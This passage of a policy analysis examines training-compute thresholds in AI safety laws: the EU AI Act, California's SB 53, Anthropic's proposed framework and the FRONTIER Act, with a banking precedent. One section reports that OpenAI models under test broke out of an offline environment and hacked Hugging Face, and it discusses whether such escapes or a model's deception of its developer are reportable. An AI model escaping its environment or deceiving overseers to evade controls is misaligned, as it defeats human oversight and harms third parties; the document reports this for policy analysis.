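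| The cost of development | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Poor proxy for risk, and quickly outdated |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Little agreement on which tests to trust |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not know it |

The working group thought generic developer-level thresholds were generally undesirable. Thresholds based on a developer's size could miss a company such as DeepSeek and catch a huge firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids the second error by counting only spending on AI, but it may still miss a company such as DeepSeek.

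The group also advised against using training compute alone. It found risk tests and impact measures more promising in principle, because they are closer to what most safety laws address, but not yet practical. It wanted each threshold to fit its law's purpose, so it thought an exemption meant to protect start-ups could reasonably depend on revenue, while a rule against misuse could depend on what models can do.

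The group partly disagreed with the usual case for compute as a measure that outsiders can check. It argued that other evaluators can repeat a test on a finished model, whereas checking training compute may require access to the developer's computing records. It also warned against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law applies to them. An earlier AI law in New York allowed this, and few companies reported that they were covered.

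SB 53 combines two kinds of threshold that the group had doubts about, compute and a standard measure of company size. The combination is easier to defend than either part alone, because the revenue test protects small firms and the compute test excludes large companies that don't train frontier models. But both tests only remove models from coverage, and the law has nothing like Europe's power to designate models that would bring any back.

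### Changing the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The European Parliament and the EU governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. A new threshold could therefore take effect within months of the Commission's decision, though drafting and consultation also take time.

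As of October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power on the 10^25 threshold, though the EU amended the Act itself that summer. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but did not delay the systemic-risk duties for the largest models.

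An earlier version of California's SB 53 allowed the state's Attorney General to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced this power with a slower procedure. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must report on whether it recommends updating the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

If the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and legislators pass it that autumn, it would normally take effect in January 2028. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that required 10^26 FLOP at the time of the recommendation would require 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP by then. The department should therefore recommend the threshold that will be right when the law takes effect.

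The law's instructions for these reports also mix up two targets. The California Legislature tells the department to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This target is relative, and meeting it usually requires raising the threshold over time. The definition of catastrophic risk sets an absolute target, which requires lowering the threshold.

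Other advice may arrive sooner. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Governor Newsom signed an order on 18 September 2026 convening experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's existing AI safety laws.

A legislature could avoid these delays by writing a formula into the law, much as tax laws adjust income brackets for inflation. For an absolute target, the law might divide the threshold by three every year. The gain in efficiency is uncertain, so the formula would almost certainly be wrong, but it could still be more accurate than a fixed number. The table starts from a correct threshold of 10^26 and shows the error after three years.

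| True yearly gain in efficiency | Correct threshold (FLOP) | Error if fixed at 10^26 | Error if divided by three each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.25 × 10^25 | 8 times too high | 3.4 times too low |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 27 times too high | None |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 | 216 times too high | 8 times too high |

The formula comes closer to the correct threshold, measured as a ratio, than the fixed threshold does whenever the true gain is more than about 1.7-fold a year. But it can turn under-inclusion into over-inclusion, as in the first row. The calculation also ignores better defences, which would make the correct threshold fall more slowly. A legislator could limit these errors by giving the formula an expiry date, so that someone has to check it every few years.

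A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest training run so far, also updates automatically, but developers can't easily predict it. If one company trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold immediately rises to 10^27, and the law stops covering a rival's model trained with 5 × 10^26. Regulators would also need a reliable figure for the largest run, which outsiders' estimates don't provide. If regulators announced one official number each January, developers would know the threshold for the year, but it could be up to a year out of date.

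| Procedure | Delay | Can developers predict the threshold? | Where lobbyists can press |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Months | Until the next act | The Commission, Parliament and governments |
| Californian recommendation and bill | About a year or more | Yes, usually months ahead | The department and every new bill |
| Automatic formula | None | Yes, years ahead | The original law |
| Relative threshold | None | Only with rivals' figures | The official estimate of the largest run |

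Any change to the threshold also needs a rule for existing models. A lower threshold could impose duties on a developer that had planned its training run under the old one. Applying the change only to new runs would be fairer to developers, but it would exempt dangerous models that already exist.

SB 53's history shows how much lobbying can matter. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the law as weakened after tech industry lobbying. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says more neutrally that legislators narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. Legislators raised the revenue test fivefold, excluded all foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. The first two changes can only reduce over-inclusion and add misses, while the third makes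 later misses harder to correct.

The original bill may have been too broad, so the changes weren't necessarily wrong. But companies burdened by false positives are likely to exert more pressure than the people a missed model might harm, because the companies know their costs and can hire lobbyists, while the people at risk don't know who they are.

### The bank threshold that Congress raised

American bank regulation offers a precedent for raising a threshold. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision, including stress tests, on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Regional banks complained that this threshold was over-inclusive. In 2015, Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked a Senate committee to raise it, arguing that banks like his posed no systemic risk.

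Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank standards to $250 billion in 2018. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but in 2019 it adopted lighter rules for most of those banks. Silicon Valley Bank then grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, still below the new threshold.

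In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed. The government guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit, because it feared the failure would spread to other banks. By that judgement, the bank was in the target class and the $250 billion threshold had missed it.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its review of the failure, published in April 2023. The first cause it listed was that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage basic risks. It also criticised the Federal Reserve's supervisors, who did not fully grasp the bank's weaknesses as it grew and were too slow to make it fix the ones they found.

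The review attributed some of the trouble to the change in the rules. It found that the Federal Reserve's response to the 2018 law, together with less assertive supervision, had lowered standards and made supervision less effective. Under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have had to meet the full requirement for holding cash and easily sold assets. The review estimated that the bank would have fallen about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

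But the review said that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient, though they might not have saved it, and it did not conclude that raising the threshold caused the failure. In terms of the cut-off formula, the stricter requirements would probably have averted some harm, though the amount is unknown.

The Federal Reserve could have applied stricter rules to Silicon Valley Bank without another act of Congress, but it chose lighter ones. The European Commission has a similar discretion to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. Such a power catches the cases a high threshold misses only if the regulator has the evidence and the will to use it.

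One failure can't show that $250 billion was the wrong threshold, because a fair count would include what the change saved the banks that did not fail. Size was also a poor guide to Silicon Valley Bank's problems. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to rush to withdraw their money, and the bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. A second test based on uninsured deposits might have identified the bank without imposing stricter supervision on every bank of its size.

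## Applying the steps to the American dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised President Trump on AI, objected that the lower threshold would burden small developers whose models are far from the frontier. In early December, an Anthropic co-founder wrote that most of the models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, the state laws do not cover most of the new models from one of the world's leading developers.

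### The competing proposals

Anthropic (2026) proposes regulating a developer only if it trains models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI (adjusted for inflation) or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, hire an independent evaluator and maintain a security programme.

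Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft federal bill. On 16 October it confirmed that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft is private, and public accounts don't make clear whether it keeps the revenue and spending tests. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), attributes those tests to the June framework rather than to the bill. But it also describes the bill as putting the framework's ideas into legal form, so the bill probably keeps the tests.

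The main rival is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Its text, dated 22 July, keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 and counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. The bill reserves its main duties for "large" developers and adds reviews by licensed outside organisations for "very large" ones. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also stayed close to the state definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

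| | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Size test | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | For heavier duties only: more than $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10^25 | For all duties: more than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Not settled; an agency reviews the criteria at least yearly |
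| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Large: over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | The Commerce Department, upwards only |

### How much compute frontier models use

Sacks made his objection in mid-October, in a post that began by asking whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces the opening lines, in which he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". He thought the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the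 proposed threshold.

That figure is plausible for the largest training runs. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, and if the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would have passed 10^27 by early 2026.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made the opposing claim a few days later. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these were at the frontier. He didn't name the models or explain which operations he was counting.

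Both men could be right, because Sacks was describing the biggest models and McCandlish some of the most capable ones. A tenfold gap in compute between two frontier models would not be surprising, given the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found. But if both are right, the hundredfold gap is a poor argument against Anthropic's threshold. Some frontier models would exceed 10^25 by less than a factor of ten, and a rule based on the largest training run would miss them.

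McCandlish's claim is hard to check. He has direct knowledge that outsiders lack, and he works for a company that wants the lower threshold. Whether a model falls below 10^26 also depends on which compute is counted. Suppose a model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP in its initial training and another 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. If he counted only the initial run, the model is below 10^26, but California counts both, so its law would cover the model. Distillation can have the opposite effect by keeping a capable model's official total below 10^26.

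Epoch AI speculatively estimated that Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Either Anthropic's later models mostly used less, or outsiders have been overestimating Anthropic's training compute. Such overestimates would also affect forecasts of how many models will cross each threshold, which rely on the same kind of estimate.

Even if McCandlish is right, his statement supports a threshold below 10^26 but doesn't show that it should be 10^25. If the frontier Claude models used between 6 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover them all and exclude models that used between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. If one of the Claude models used 2 × 10^25, that threshold would miss it. Anthropic could narrow the range of suitable thresholds by publishing the models' compute totals, counted by California's method. The European Commission should already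 know which Claude models on the European market exceed 10^25, because developers have to notify it, but it may not know by how much.

### The target each side assumes

When Sacks asks whether 10^25 is "still the frontier," he defines the target relative to the leading models. Suppose the target class is models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. If the largest run is 10^27, the threshold should be 10^26, and every model between 10^25 and 10^26 that Anthropic's rule covers is a false positive.

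Anthropic's framework mainly has an absolute target. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and warns that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a capability test may have to replace the threshold.

Some of the disagreement would therefore remain even if Sacks and Anthropic agreed about how much compute was used to train every model. McCandlish's argument is useful because it doesn't depend on accepting Anthropic's target. If models below 10^26 are among the most capable of the day, 10^26 produces false negatives under a relative target as well. Sacks could reply that these models are exceptions, but nobody can assess that claim without knowing how many other developers trained frontier models with so little compute.

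The *FRONTIER Act* states its target more clearly than most laws do. It instructs the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, to set thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude those whose activities do not. The official must therefore reduce both over-inclusion and under-inclusion, but the target is absolute, and the Act gives no guidance on how many harmless models are worth covering to catch one dangerous one.

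### What the size tests do to the small-developer objection

Sacks argued that the rule would help richer companies against smaller rivals because they could more easily afford to comply. This is a strong objection to a threshold of 10^25 on its own. Heim and Koessler put the rent for a run of that size at about $7 million in 2024, and many start-ups can raise that much. If the duties cost $5 million a year, they would take a sixth of the revenue of a company that earns $30 million, but only 1% for a company that earns $500 million.

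Under the June framework, the first company would have no obligations. EconoTimes does not mention the size tests in its account of Sacks's argument. If the bill still contains those tests, they answer most of his argument.

The details matter, though, because the federal proposals measure size differently. The table applies each rule to four invented developers. Each has trained one model, and its annual figures have stayed the same for three years.

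| Developer | Model (FLOP) | Annual AI revenue | Annual AI spending | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act's duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 8 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $6 billion | No | Yes | No |
| Start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million | $100 million | No | No | No |
| Laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Lighter duties | Yes | No |
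| Mid-sized developer | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | $400 million | Lighter duties | No | Yes |

None of the three rules covers the start-up, so this kind of company gives a legislator little reason to choose between them. Anthropic's lower threshold mainly adds efficient models made by rich companies, such as the established laboratory's. Anthropic's rule also covers the laboratory with no product, because high spending alone is enough, while the *FRONTIER Act* requires revenue as well. The mid-sized developer may be a false negative for Anthropic's framework, since it would have no obligations even though its model used twenty times the proposed compute threshold.

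Sacks predicted that the bill would "eventually" reach most of Silicon Valley, and the size tests may not keep companies outside it for long. Epoch AI reports in *An update on AI's most important number* that, as of late 2025, every dedicated model developer except OpenAI and Anthropic earned less than $1 billion a year. But AI companies can grow quickly. One that earns $100 million a year and doubles its revenue annually would pass $500 million in about two years and four months, and adjusting for inflation would barely delay this.

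By then the company is hardly a small developer. Sacks's worry is stronger when applied to large firms that are not at the frontier. Suppose a software company with $2 billion in AI revenue trains a customer-service model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It can easily afford the duties, but if the model is harmless, covering it is still a false positive, and cheaper computing will make such cases more common. Still, "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration, because a company that only builds a product on someone else's model hasn't trained one.

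It is less clear how the threshold applies to fine-tuning. Anthropic's scope provisions refer to developing models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training. A company that makes small changes to an open model someone else trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could be said to have developed a model that required that much. A bill would need to specify whether the original training counts, or a company could cross the threshold with very little computing of its own.

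Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. Axios' *Two hours that changed AI* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts its expected revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, about 22 times the framework's annual revenue test. It could pay for almost any reporting duty, and it would benefit from rules that held back smaller rivals. The size tests weaken the suspicion that it wants such rules, since they exempt the rivals least able to pay.

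Anthropic also has an interest in who enforces the law. According to The Straits Times, the US government forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Baker Botts reports that under the draft bill only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Other federal agencies could not suspend the model. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic therefore has reasons to want the bill that are unrelated to whether 10^25 is the right compute threshold.

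Sacks invests in start-ups, and he served an administration that has resisted binding AI rules. His preferred outcome would leave more companies unregulated, including some that investors like him may own. These interests do not make his arithmetic about training runs less plausible.

### The Hugging Face attack

The two sides also have a real incident to argue about. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an offline environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state's safety law did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called its narrowness a mistake.

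McCandlish cited a Californian review as finding that the 10^26 threshold had kept incidents such as this one out of scope. If the models used less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have excluded them. But SB 53 also restricts which incidents count, regardless of compute. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also describes the law's bar for reportable incidents as high. An attack that injured nobody might therefore not be reportable, even if the model was far above the threshold.

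Lowering the threshold to 10^25 wouldn't remove that obstacle, and Anthropic's framework keeps it. The *FRONTIER Act* has the higher compute threshold but treats any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident. The effect on an escape that hurts nobody depends on both rules:

| The model used | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Covers the model, but loss of control alone is not reportable | Does not cover the model |
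| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Covers the model, but loss of control alone is not reportable | Covers the model and requires a report |

Both texts also count it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which might cover some escapes. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether an attack during a hacking test qualifies. A legislator who wants every escape reported should change the definition of an incident as well as the threshold.

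The incident is limited evidence about the target class. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, so the attack was not a catastrophe by California's definition. It does show that a model can carry out a cyberattack without a person directing it, which is one of the abilities the definition lists. A regulator could reasonably treat it as a near miss and raise its estimate of the probability that similar models are dangerous. But the regulator would need to know how much compute those models used before using the attack as an argument for 10^25.

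Other laws still apply to a model that SB 53 doesn't cover. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack, under public nuisance law and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The allegations are unproven. But a lawsuit can only follow an attack, whereas a safety framework or an outside evaluation might prevent one.

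### What California's November report recommends

Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September, and its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is probably the one McCandlish cited. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with outside experts and published it on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu Agency. Newsom presented the report two days later.

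According to CalMatters, the main recommendations are that the state license independent auditors, gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incident and disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. This disclosure requirement would use compute to monitor a particular activity rather than to decide which models the law covers.

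Neither CalMatters nor UA.News mentions the 10^26 threshold, and descriptions of the report's scope differ. The governor's press release, which Random Lengths News reprinted, refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. If the standards applied to every AI company, there would be far more false positives than under Anthropic's proposal.

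McCandlish may have meant a different review. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 each year, and it is collecting comments on the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer through a form on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. This review bears more directly on the 10^26 threshold than the emergency powers do.

Two policy institutes published long reports on the state laws that autumn. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's system for years. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before stricter rules. On that view, a false negative deprives the public of information as well as safety, because a model that escapes the duties adds no evidence. Two contributors to the report have since joined companies with a stake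 in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers by their spending, is at OpenAI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Governor Newsom has a political reason to look strict with AI companies and a fiscal reason not to drive them away. CalMatters describes him as widely expected to run for president, and he has presented the report as a contrast with Trump's approach. But the Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus.

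### Who could move the threshold later

The proposals differ in both where the threshold starts and how it can change. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them, which can correct over-inclusion but not under-inclusion.

In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi describes an early condemnation of the bill on the grounds that the regulator could move the thresholds, which alarmed people who release open models. The restriction in the July text addresses that fear by not letting the regulator lower the thresholds to extend the law to smaller developers.

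But the restriction fits badly with the target. The Under Secretary must take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account and must cover the models that present catastrophic risk. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen to about a ninth by the first compulsory review. The Under Secretary would then have good evidence for lowering the threshold but no power to lower it. Raising it would serve the target only if society's defences had improved faster than training methods.

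Anthropic's framework calls for yearly reviews and allows the threshold to be raised, lowered or replaced by a test of capabilities. That suits an absolute target better, but it strengthens Sacks's worry about what the rule will "eventually" cover. A company can come under the framework because its revenue grows, it trains a larger model, or an agency lowers the threshold. Anthropic says procedural and judicial safeguards should limit the agency's discretion, but it doesn't specify how far the threshold could fall.

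### Where the disagreement is about costs

Neither side has published a ratio for how much worse a false negative is than a false positive. Anthropic emphasises severe, hard-to-reverse harms, which suggests that it considers the ratio high. Sacks emphasises the burden on start-ups and the advantage to established companies, so he presumably puts it lower. A calculation with invented numbers can show when this difference matters.

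Suppose that the duties cost a company $5 million for work that covers all its models, such as security and risk reports, plus $300,000 for each model. A company with a model above 10^26 already pays the $5 million. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 costs it only $300,000 for each extra model. A company whose only model is between the two thresholds would pay $5.3 million for it. These costs give the following cut-off probabilities:

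| Harm averted | Cut-off for an extra model from a company already covered | Cut-off for a newly covered company's only model |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1.5% | 26.5% |
| $5 million | 6% | Over 100% |

A sceptic might think models between 10^25 and 10^26 have a 2% chance of being dangerous, while a supporter of the lower threshold thinks the chance is 10%. If the duties avert $20 million of harm, then despite disagreeing about the risk, both should want to cover the extra models from companies already under the rule, and neither should want to cover the newcomer. Sacks conceded something close to this when he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

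If the duties avert only $5 million in harm, the supporter should still cover the extra models and the sceptic should not. They could then argue about evidence, such as how models in that range do on tests of biological or hacking skills. They could also disagree about values, which no list of training compute totals will settle, because the harm averted depends on how much weight each gives to unlikely disasters.

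Anthropic's framework adds fairly little work for each extra model. A developer needs a new system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, only for a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. The regular risk report, however, must cover every model the company offers to outsiders. A small distilled model from a large company would therefore get some scrutiny even if its own compute total was far below 10^25. Neither compute threshold could achieve this alone.

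Heavier duties also justify a higher threshold unless they prevent proportionately more harm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the *FRONTIER Act*, according to The Straits Times. So someone could consistently support 10^25 for the weaker bill and 10^26 for the stronger one.

The public seems to worry more about under-regulation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. This is weak evidence of what they think about a 10^25 threshold, since hardly anyone has a view on how many operations should trigger regulation, and people who accept slower development may not accept a burden on a particular start-up.

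Congress will probably have to compromise on the threshold. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, by Wiblin's count, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes. Disagreements over definitions and scope have blocked AI bills before, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Applying a 10^25 threshold only to large companies would give Sacks much of what he asked for, provided the bill itself includes the size tests.
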